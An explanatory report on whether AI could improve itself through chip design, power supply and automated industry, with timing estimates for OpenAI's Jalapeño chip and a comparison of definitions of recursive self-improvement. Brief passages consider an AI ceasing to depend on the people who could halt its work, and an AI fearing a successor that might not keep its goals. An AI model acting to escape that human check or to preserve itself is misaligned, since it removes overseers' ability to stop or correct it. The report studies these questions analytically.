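Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip, started a company to automate all of chip design. At its launch, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) said it aimed to "close the recursive self-improvement loop between AI and the chips that fuel it". Investors, including Nvidia, soon valued it at $4 billion.

Designers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and improve each separately. Ricursive wants its AI to improve the whole chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), a report of a talk by Ricursive's founders. Goldie argued that companies have to be very selective about which chips they design when a design takes up to two years, but could make specialized chips for many uses if it took a week.

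There is little evidence so far to test this against. When Ricursive raised most of its money, it had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. It has since released a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a headline score of 80.5 on a programming test. Programming skill is useful for writing hardware code, but the test doesn't measure chip design.

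Goldie expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years and wants to meet it with more efficient chips, not 10,000 times as many data centres. Better chip design alone is unlikely to be enough. Epoch estimates that present chip technology can become only about 200 times as efficient. If that is right, the remaining factor of 50 has to come from better algorithms, more electricity or a new kind of chip.

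### What slows a factory down

A new kind of chip usually needs a new manufacturing process, which takes physical work as well as computation. A factory builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. A superintelligent AI might find ways to get more wafers through each machine, or design a better machine, but ASML and its suppliers would still have to build and install it.

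New materials are slow to introduce for a different reason. Simulation could narrow thousands of candidate chemicals to a few, but engineers would still have to test whether those few contaminate factory equipment or fail after years of use. They can speed up ageing by running chips hot and at high voltage, but the tests still take weeks.

Another obstacle is the unwritten skill that specialists teach their apprentices. An AI might learn it faster by monitoring every machine in a factory at once, but it would need the factory operator's permission and many sensors.

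Intelligence might help most with yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer, a simple formula gives the share of chips that have none:

**Yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)**

Suppose each chip has an area of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, and that 60 fit on a wafer.

| Defects per square centimetre | Chips without a defect | Good chips per wafer |
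|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 40 |

Halving the defects from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles a factory's output without new machines. The next halving adds only about 50%. Designers can also make defects matter less. Jalapeño, for example, has built-in spare parts, so a chip with some faulty cores can still be useful.

To reduce defects, engineers change a step, send wafers through the factory and examine the results. If that takes three months, they get only four attempts a year at any problem that shows up in finished chips. An AI could learn more from each attempt by trying different changes on different wafers and catching faults partway through. It could also get results sooner if the factory gave its test wafers priority, since wafers spend much of their time waiting for the next machine. But a factory can't give every wafer priority,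 so this would speed up experiments more than production.

### A better design doesn't add factory capacity

Advanced chip factories have little spare capacity. Bolt Graphics, a start-up, has chosen a manufacturing process from 2020 for its first product to avoid competing for scarce wafers, according to Engadget's *Bolt Graphics powers on its first Zeus GPU*. Packaging, which joins processors to their memory, is another recurring bottleneck, and high-bandwidth memory is also scarce.

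Jalapeño uses the same manufacturing process, type of packaging and generation of memory as Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin. While these are in short supply, making an extra Jalapeño probably means making one fewer of some other AI chip. A new design can make each chip faster or more efficient, but the industry still makes about the same number of chips in total.

The best design therefore depends on which resource is scarcest. At peak, a Jalapeño processor does about 23% less arithmetic than a Rubin processor of similar size, but it is rated at 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 for Rubin. That trade-off makes sense for OpenAI, which Shan and colleagues describe as short of data-centre power. A company with plenty of power but too few wafers might prefer Rubin.

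### One trip round the loop

Jalapeño also gives a rough idea of how long the chip technology loop takes. OpenAI finished nine months of design in November 2025. By late August 2026 its engineers had been testing working chips for three months, so the first must have arrived around May. *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reported in June that samples were running AI models in the laboratory. OpenAI plans to put the first chips into data centres by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027. Training a new model on the extra computing power would take about three more months.

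The table adds up the time these stages take. The second column of figures shows the times if AI could design the chip in a week, and the last shows them if manufacturing, testing and the build-up of supply also took half as long.

| Stage | Jalapeño (months) | Design in a week | Later stages also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design to tape-out | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tape-out to first working chips | 6 | 6 | 3 |
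| Working chips to first use in data centres | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| First use to large supply | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Training a successor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** | **28** | **16** |

Designing the chip in a week, as Ricursive aims to do, would make the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. A company that trained a successor as soon as the first chips were in use would wait 25 months instead of 37, but it would have few chips to work with.

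Even this overstates how directly Jalapeño would help build a successor model, because OpenAI did not design the chip for training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that the compact number format in which it is fastest may not be precise enough for training. OpenAI will still depend heavily on Nvidia for that work, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño could help indirectly by serving users, which would free Nvidia's chips to train the successor.

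An established chipmaker can be quicker. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025 and began shipping systems about ten months later, while OpenAI expects 13 months between tape-out and first use.

Companies also start work on the next chip before the current one is in service. OpenAI is well into the design of its second generation and has begun planning a third. HotHardware reports that the second is due in 2028, with new versions every year after that. But a new chip every year doesn't mean feedback every year, since the models helping to design the second generation can't have benefited from Jalapeño, which has yet to enter service. In the 37 months that one chip loop takes, an AI company could complete a three-month software loop 12 times.

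### How short could the trip get?

An optimist would say that today's delays come from the limits of today's engineers. Better simulation could replace many physical tests. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the Jalapeño chip's performance to within 5%, so engineers can test software before running it on real hardware. Once the chips arrived, the team took less than two weeks to more than double the chips' output at some settings. On selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

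Getting more designs right the first time would save more time. Suppose every design that fails the first time needs one more six-month trip through the factory. With a first-time success rate of 14%, the average delay is about five months. If AI raised the rate to 90%, the delay would fall to a little over two weeks. An AI could also send several designs to the factory at once and keep the best, instead of trying them one after another.

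It could use reprogrammable chips, which engineers can rewire with software, to run some tests without having a new chip made. But these are a poor substitute for the finished product. The one Bolt first ran its design on used 35 watts, while Bolt's own small test chip uses 1.4 watts.

Even an AI that made no mistakes would have to wait for a factory to make its first chips, and then to make enough of them to matter. If the chips needed a new manufacturing process, it would also have to wait for the equipment. It could order the machines early, but it would have to choose them before the research was finished, and ordering early doesn't help much if the supplier is already at full capacity.

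*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why such a minimum matters. If each trip round a feedback loop takes a fixed time, capability can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the improvement on each trip. It can still grow very fast. If chips became ten times as efficient every 16 months, chips alone would give growth of about 5.6 times a year. But at that pace the AI would use up the 200-fold improvement that Epoch allows for present chip technology in about three years, and would then need a new technology and the factories to make it.

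## Could it secure more electricity and build the plant it needs?

New chips add to the demand for electricity, but the world as a whole is not short of it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. It also expects the world's total electricity consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). On those figures, total consumption will grow more than four times as much in two years as data centre consumption will in five.

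Companies have more trouble getting electricity to the places where they want to put chips. More than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of power plants, storage and large users are waiting to connect to a grid, Infobae reports. That is about 20 times the capacity of all the world's data centres, which Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts at 120 GW. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power can be up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030.

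The queues make the shortage look larger than it is, because developers announce more data centres than they will build. Marex (2026), a financial firm, calls the surplus "bragawatts". Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids can supply at peak. The IEA expects some of them never to be built, according to the same article.

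Local opposition also causes delays. Residents often blame data centres for higher electricity bills, although the IEA has not found a clear link so far. Developers can't easily build far from residents. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*).

AI sites have still grown quickly. The estimated capacity of the 93 sites the IEA tracks rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. They should reach about 50 GW when complete, an average of roughly 540 MW each.

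### Is power the bottleneck now?

CSIS argues that electricity is a bigger constraint than chips, because the big cloud companies cannot get enough power for the chips they already own. A Tom's Hardware article also calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck. The IEA report behind that article is less definite, and forecasts years of shortages in chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

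Record memory prices count against CSIS's view. If most companies had more chips than they could power, they would have little reason to pay so much for the memory needed to make more chips. Some may be buying early for sites that will open later, and CSIS could still be right about places like Northern Virginia. Most likely, memory limits the industry as a whole in late 2026, while power limits many individual sites.

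Power could be the harder problem. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by currentclimatedp, reports that the IEA puts the wait for high-end memory at one to two years, for transformers at two to three years and for gas turbines at five years. Manufacturers are cautious about building new factories, so a large order paid for in advance might shorten the wait more than a better turbine design would.

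### From the quickest remedy to the slowest

An AI short of power could do several things, which would take very different amounts of time. The first three times in the table are rough guesses, and the rest are reported waits.

| Remedy | Time before it helps |
|---|---|
| Programs that use less energy for each task | Days to months |
| Better control of cooling | Weeks to months |
| A grid connection that the operator can cut at busy times | Months to a few years |
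| New renewable power plant | 1–5 years |
| New transformers | 2–3 years |
| New gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Ordinary grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |

The AI would first reduce the energy each task uses, because that needs no construction. The IEA estimates that the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But tasks that involve long reasoning or many steps can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, and a thousandfold increase would cancel three years of tenfold savings.

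The IEA's figure includes the work of human engineers, so it does not measure AI's contribution. The faster programs that AI wrote for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are better evidence, because a chip that finishes a task sooner at the same power uses less energy.

Improving cooling offers smaller gains. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, but a site can make that saving only once. If cooling accounts for 0.2 of the 1.4 kilowatts that each chip needs in the illustrative 100-megawatt data centre, cutting cooling energy by 40% would let the site run about 76,000 chips instead of 71,000, a gain of 6%. Even cooling that used no energy would add only 17%.

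The IEA projects that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year across the wider energy system by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if energy companies overcame the barriers to using them. That is more than seven times what data centres used in 2025, but saving fuel at a steelworks does not supply electricity to a data centre that lacks it. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. A superintelligent AI could supply those skills, but it would still need the companies' data and permission to control their equipment.

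Flexible demand looks more promising. The illustrative data centre needs another 40 megawatts to run all its chips. If the grid operator could supply them except during the busiest 5% of hours, the site would average 138 megawatts instead of 100, without a new power station. During those busy hours, an AI could pause experiments and send users' requests elsewhere. The IEA recommends that grid operators consider faster connections for data centres that accept such limits.

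Existing connections may also have spare capacity. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, which is less than half of the 120 GW that Tom's Hardware reports for late 2026. Some of the gap is growth since 2025, and some is a margin for peaks and breakdowns. But the IEA notes that data centres often reserve larger connections than they need at first and grow into them gradually. An AI that predicted each site's demand accurately could help grid operators use the spare capacity in the meantime.

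The AI could be less flexible than this suggests. The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, as thousands of chips start and stop together. Operators need batteries to smooth the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Software that staggered the work might reduce the number of batteries needed, but would probably slow it down.

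### Building power plants on site

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection sometimes generate their own electricity. CSIS reports that Elon Musk's xAI rented mobile gas generators for its data centre in Memphis. This is quick but hard to do on a large scale, because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up.

A private power plant also has to be larger than the load it serves, because it has no grid as backup. The IEA estimates that it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the load. To supply the missing 40 megawatts, the owner would need 52 to 68 megawatts of generators.

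Plans for on-site power are a poor guide to what companies will build. Kauf counted 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres in June 2026, while Tom's Hardware reported 180 GW of on-site power in November. According to currentclimatedp, only 5.6 GW of the 70 GW proposed is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030.

An AI could also design a new kind of power plant. Technology companies have signed agreements to buy electricity from small modular reactors, which are nuclear plants that manufacturers would build largely in factories. But a better reactor would need many of the same permits, transformers and cables as an ordinary one, and someone would still have to build the first one.

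The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, tripling the electricity would account for less than six months of that growth. Most of the growth over the five years would have to come from more efficient chips and algorithms.

### Machines that build more machines

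People make the turbines, lay the cables and build the chip factories. If robots could do all this work, including making more robots, physical industry could grow much faster. Researchers at Forethought call this an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and eventually factories build things with atomic precision.

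Forethought argues that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Good ideas for algorithms may get harder to find, but twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as they have the materials.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it owns. He assumes that AI can do all human intellectual work and therefore operate robots. He then replaces human labour with robots and chips and works out the fastest growth at which every industry still gets its inputs. In his model, physical output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

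A simple example gives similar figures. Suppose an industrial complex, with its own mines, robots and power plant, produces enough each year to maintain itself and build one copy. If all the output goes into copies, there are two complexes after one year and four after two. If half goes to consumers, the number grows by 50% a year and doubles about every 20 months, which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. If all the output goes into copies but each copy needs an extra year of construction before it produces anything, the number eventually doubles about every 17 months.

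Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A robot that cost $30,000 and did the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. Binder finds that growth would barely slow even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes.

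Growth would start slowly, because there are few capable robots and not many machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. An AI would not have to wait for that, because data centres used only about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and could double their consumption by taking about another 1.7%.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times as short as a week. Growth that fast would take technology that nobody has built, since it is about 50 times as fast as Binder's estimate, which relies on existing production methods. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson puts the doubling times of the foraging, farming and industrial eras at about 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years. Three eras are too few to predict a fourth, but growth sped up from each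 era to the next, which is a good reason not to treat today's rate as a natural maximum.

### Gearboxes, permits and skilled workers

Raw materials are not the main obstacle in Binder's calculation. Mining makes up only about 1% of the automated economy's output, so even a large rise in mining costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

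A bigger weakness is that figures for whole industries can hide a shortage of one part. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) counts the parts that robots need. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots could use, but only about 3 million of the precision planetary gearboxes that move a robot's heavier joints. A humanoid needs about six of these, so current production could supply at most 500,000 robots a year, even if robot makers bought every gearbox.

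More factories could make these gearboxes, which are much easier to produce than chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output by 10 to 30 times. But a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Production can grow faster when the need is urgent. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold before. Synthetic rubber, however, took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite enormous government spending.

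Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AI matching human intellectual work. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

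Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. A robot running around the clock works as many hours as about four people on 40-hour weeks. If each robot also worked as fast as a person, one year's production would do the work of about 40 million people. A shortage of ordinary labour would therefore matter most for the first wave of factories.

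Specialists may be harder to replace. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. But this depends on people learning the remaining task fairly quickly, so it would work badly for a task few people know how to do, such as adjusting the optics of a lithography machine.

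Permits are harder to model. Binder accepts that regulation would slow construction, but expects some state or country to allow it for the profits. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with him, gives a doubling time of about a year even under heavy regulation. That may be right for the world economy over decades, but looser rules elsewhere are less help to a company with chips already waiting in Virginia, which would have to find another site with power and might need government permission to send the chips abroad.

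### Who does the building?

While people do the construction, an AI can speed up only part of it. It could plan the work, order parts early and guide less experienced workers through difficult jobs. But suppose a power project spends four years waiting for permits and equipment and one year on building. Doubling the speed of building would shorten the project only from five years to four and a half. The AI would gain more by shortening the wait, which means persuading officials to decide sooner and suppliers to expand.

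An AI with enough capable robots could build more power stations at once as the number of robots grew, instead of competing for the same builders. It might not finish the first one much sooner, because it would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

The other difference is who can stop the work. Workers who do one task in 20 might hardly slow growth at first, but they could halt it in a day by refusing to do that task. An AI would stop depending on people only if its machines could make and repair everything they relied on, including their own chips. A data centre with its own gas generators does not need the grid, but it still needs people to deliver the gas and replace worn turbine blades.

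## When does this count as recursive self-improvement?

An AI could design chips, plan a power station and guide the people who build it without changing its own code. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some AI companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others use it only for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The article quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic says it hasn't happened yet, but they can both be right because they mean different things by the term.

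### Getting better at getting better

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing counts a change as recursive self-improvement only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task.

A compiler can improve itself once without getting any better at improving programs. Compilers translate code into instructions a chip can run, and a good one also makes the code faster. An engineer can run a compiler on its own code to produce one that finishes sooner. But the new compiler makes the same changes to any program as the old one did, so repeating the process gains nothing.

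The chess program AlphaZero is a harder case. It learned by playing against itself, so as it got stronger, it had better games to learn from, which made it stronger still. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive improvement that works through data. It doesn't meet Yudkowsky's stricter standard, because the learning procedure stayed the same throughout and skill at chess doesn't help design a better one.

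Zhang and colleagues use a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to rank such cases. The lowest level is a program that changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, such as a computer virus that rewrites itself. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better within a fixed method and eventually runs into diminishing returns. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving itself. They conclude that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong form.

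Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that by 2008 Yudkowsky was describing something more specific, an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, or "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (the computer's working memory). An AI that takes over the work of human researchers and builds a different system does not fit that description. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an online post, makes a similar distinction. It calls recursive self-improvement "easy" when AIs working as researchers build other AI, and "hard" when an AI gives itself a more efficient design but keeps exactly the same memories and goals.

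The distinction affects how fast the process could go and why an AI might want to start it. A rewritten program could be running within seconds, while a leading model takes about three months to train. Salib's main objection to self-improvement, that an AI would have reason to fear its successor, also wouldn't apply to an AI that was sure to keep its goals. But neither advantage is certain, because most of what today's models know is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would an ordinary program. For now, training a new model is much easier than finding the right numbers to change in an old one.

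### A program that proves its upgrades are worthwhile

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the purest example of a program that rewrites itself. It can change any part of its own code, including the part that looks for changes. It starts with a formal description of its code, its hardware and its goal. While it works, it searches for a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than carrying on as before, and it makes the change only when it finds such a proof.

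If the machine doesn't make a change, it keeps searching for others, so it has to prove that making the change now is better than waiting. For example, before installing a rewrite that seemed to double its speed, it would have to prove that the gain was real and worth the time, and that searching longer could not be expected to produce a better result.

This guarantee is very hard to obtain. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can do. These theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine might therefore have to pass up a rewrite that would improve it, because it cannot prove the improvement. A more ordinary difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove that a new training method will produce a better model,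 so researchers have to try it.

Practical systems therefore use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the program that directs a language model but does not change the model's parameters. It uses benchmarks written by people to determine which versions are better. Zhang and colleagues find that even the most sophisticated systems of this kind depend on outside tests.

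### Full automation or faster progress?

Ord uses the term far more broadly. His definition covers both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. It applies whether people do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether progress explodes, speeds up somewhat or soon fizzles out.

The drawback of a broad definition is that it can apply to almost anything. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, describes how smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. The post calls this "weak recursion", the normal way technology develops. "Strong recursion" would require a technology that can autonomously plan and develop its successor, which has never happened as far as the post's author knows.

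Anthropic's definition is close to strong recursion. In the company's account, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe one future in which AI does much of the development while people still choose research directions and judge results. They expect enormous productivity gains from this, but reserve "full recursive self-improvement" for a future in which AI systems build their successors. Even then, they expect the pace to depend on available computing power, so their definition doesn't require AI to build the chip factories or power stations.

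Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it so inconsistently. They ask instead whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps progress accelerating even when outside inputs, such as human labour and purchased compute, aren't growing. They also distinguish AI that could do research as well and as cheaply as people from AI that actually replaces them, because slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs.

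Automation can occur without acceleration, and vice versa. Suppose AI does all the research at one laboratory, where three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 6, 8 and 11 months. A second laboratory keeps 100 human researchers, who still decide what to work on, and its doublings take 12, 9 and 6 months with no change in staff or chips. The first laboratory meets Anthropic's definition even though its progress is slowing. The second does not, but if AI is the reason its progress is speeding up, it shows self-sustaining acceleration. Ord's definition covers both laboratories.

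The automated laboratory might even meet Yudkowsky's early standard, since each of its models could be a better researcher than the last. But improvements still might not come sooner, because the remaining problems could get harder faster than the models improve.

The most useful definition for chips and power lies between these extremes. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement when AI helps make more capable AI, which is then better at making the next. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the idea in similar terms. Unlike Ord's definition, this one excludes gains that don't help produce further gains. Anthropic's definition requires people to leave the process, but this one doesn't, and it leaves open whether progress accelerates.

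### Improvement without an AI that changes itself

Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency. Its model designs a faster chip, the laboratory uses the new chips to run more experiments and train a better model, and the next doubling takes 10 months. The combination of models, chips, power and people that produces each new generation of models has improved, although the model that designed the chip is unchanged and may no longer be in use.

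Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to AI that can help even more. They use "self" in "a purely structural way" to mean that the process of improvement acts on itself, whatever the AI thinks or wants. They list algorithms, chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies among the things that AI could improve for its successors.

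Genewein and colleagues also describe two routes that need no new design. One is knowledge that later systems can reuse, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution that becomes training material. The other is division of labour. If ten AI agents learn to specialise, eight might do the work that used to take all ten, which frees two to look for further improvements. This is recursive only if the agents keep using the effort they save to find more improvements, rather than saving work once. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much specialisation will matter, since groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel.

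Other writers have looked beyond the individual AI. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* includes better hardware, resources other than AI and self-improving organisations among the ways an AI could improve, according to its table of contents. The post *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes how the same model can do more when developers give it better tools, and calls this "recursive improvement of systems, not of minds". The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Hanson, debating Yudkowsky, discussed sets of tools that improve one another.

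K. Eric Drexler developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He treated AI development as a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, training models and testing them, that separate AI services could take over. The technology as a whole could then improve recursively, even if no single service rewrote itself or aimed to improve. Developers have since built general models that can do many of these tasks, so the services are less separate than Drexler pictured. That doesn't undermine his main point, because a general model can train a successor on request without aiming to improve itself.

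Improving a whole system may also be easier than improving a single mind from within. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system can fully improve itself only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of what it is improving. For a language model, that description includes its parameters and the machinery that runs them. The researchers find no evidence that today's models have such access. A laboratory, however, keeps its training code, test results and chip layouts in files that a model can read. These files describe the laboratory incompletely, because some of what the staff know isn't written down, but they are much easier to use than a list of billions of parameters.

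### Five test cases

The table applies four of the definitions to specific cases. "Self-rewriting" is Yudkowsky's 2008 usage, "full automation" is Anthropic's and "inclusive" is Ord's. The last column shows whether the whole system becomes better at making AI. Weights are the main kind of parameter in a model.

| Case | Self-rewriting | Full automation | Inclusive | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
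| A model edits its own weights | Yes, if this changes how it thinks and not just what it knows | Only if the result is a new model and people play no part in developing it | Yes | If the edited model is better at improving AI |
| A model trains its successor | No | If it also designs the successor without people | Yes | If the successor is better at improving AI |
| A model designs its successor's chip | No | Not by itself | Probably | If the chips lead to AI that is better at improving AI |
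| A model plans a power station | No | Not by itself | Doubtful | If the power leads to such an AI |
| AI revenue buys more chips | No | No | Not unless AI also helps with the research | If the chips lead to such an AI and AI does part of the work |

A model could qualify as a Gödel machine only if it edited its own weights after proving that the edit was worthwhile. None of the cases by itself shows self-sustaining acceleration, because that depends on how the rate of progress changes over time.

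For a chip design to help the next AI, a factory must make the chip in quantity, and the chip must relieve a real shortage. The company must then use the extra computing power to develop better AI, or use it to serve customers and so free other chips for research. Finally, the new AI must be better at some part of the work that leads to the next generation, such as designing chips or improving algorithms.

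OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has not yet entered service, so it has not completed this loop. Even a completed loop might have little effect. If the extra computing power eventually led to a model that cut the time needed for the next chip from 37 months to 36, the loop would be complete but would save only about 3% of that time.

For the power station, the main condition is that a shortage of electricity is what limits the site's computing, as in the illustrative data centre with 29,000 idle chips. The AI must also have caused the increase in computing power, which it did not if engineers would have built the same station on the same day without its plan. If the plan brought a 40-megawatt station into service six months early, only the extra computing from those six months would count.

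Revenue is the weakest case. A bakery that buys a second oven with its profits also has a feedback loop, but its bread doesn't improve itself. Similarly, if people do all the research, AI revenue only funds it. The loop becomes recursive self-improvement only when AI also does some of the work of making better AI, so that the chips bought with the revenue give it more computing power for that work.

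Cunningham and colleagues do include this route in their broader models, where AI raises economic output and the output pays for more computing and data. Chips that a company buys with revenue from its AI models are part of the loop, but chips that investors fund in the hope of future profits are an outside input. The company must also be able to get more chips by spending more, which is difficult while memory is so scarce that extra spending mostly raises memory prices.

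### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that the term "recursive self-improvement" leaves a basic question unanswered, namely what the "self" is. He argues that where we draw the boundary of the system affects what we think it can do. Recent models have improved quickly at code and mathematics, where software can check their answers during training. In his view, it doesn't follow that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

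Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and soon produces only a howl. AI agents that are copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks, and they need new input from outside the loop. He also cites a study in which agents tackled questions from unpublished research papers. The agents managed the engineering but failed to change course when an approach was clearly not working.

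Genewein and colleagues read "self" structurally, so a process can act on itself without having a self in the psychological sense. We can draw the boundary of that process around a model, a laboratory or a whole industry, as long as we say which. Designing a chip isn't self-improvement if the boundary contains only a single model. If it contains the whole economy, iron tools that help to make more iron would qualify, and the term would no longer describe anything specific to AI. A boundary around everything a developer uses to make its next model is more informative, because we can then ask how much of the work inside it AI does.

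Dependence on the outside world doesn't by itself rule out self-improvement. Animals reproduce themselves even though they need food, and a laboratory can improve itself even though it buys electricity. Salvaggio's point about signals is a more serious objection. Zhang and colleagues report that models which revise their own answers without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. Genewein and colleagues agree that the process might stall or degenerate if evaluation methods can't keep up with the AI, and call this an unsolved problem.

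Chips and power stations are less exposed to this problem than many kinds of research. Engineers can time a chip, measure how much electricity it uses, and check whether a power station delivers 40 megawatts. These measurements don't depend on the model's judgment, so they can show that a design is bad even if the model rated it as good. They take longer to get than a model's opinion of its own work, but they are much harder to get wrong.

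Measurements don't determine which chip to design or whether the company would gain more from a power station. As long as people make those decisions, they are part of the system that improves itself. Ord's definition and the whole-system reading allow for this, but Anthropic's definition does not.

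## How does it differ from improvement by human researchers?

People were improving their own means of improvement long before AI could do research. Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed that four to six people develop computer tools to make themselves better programmers. They would practise on the programs their own research required, so each tool that worked would help them build the next one. He chose to start with programmers partly because a program is easier to test than most other complex designs, since anyone can see whether it works. AI companies have started with code for much the same reason.

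By 1968 the group had a shared computer with 12 screens and a pointing device called the mouse. In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart and English (1968) describe the group's "(recursive) assignment", which was to develop tools that made it better at that same assignment. Engelbart later divided an organisation's activity into doing its work, improving how it works, and improving how it improves, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*. A company that adopts a better design program is improving how it works. If it also finds a quicker way to test and choose such programs, it is improving how it improves. Engelbart called this "getting better at getting better", according to Seybold's *Doug Engelbart’s Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* (1992).

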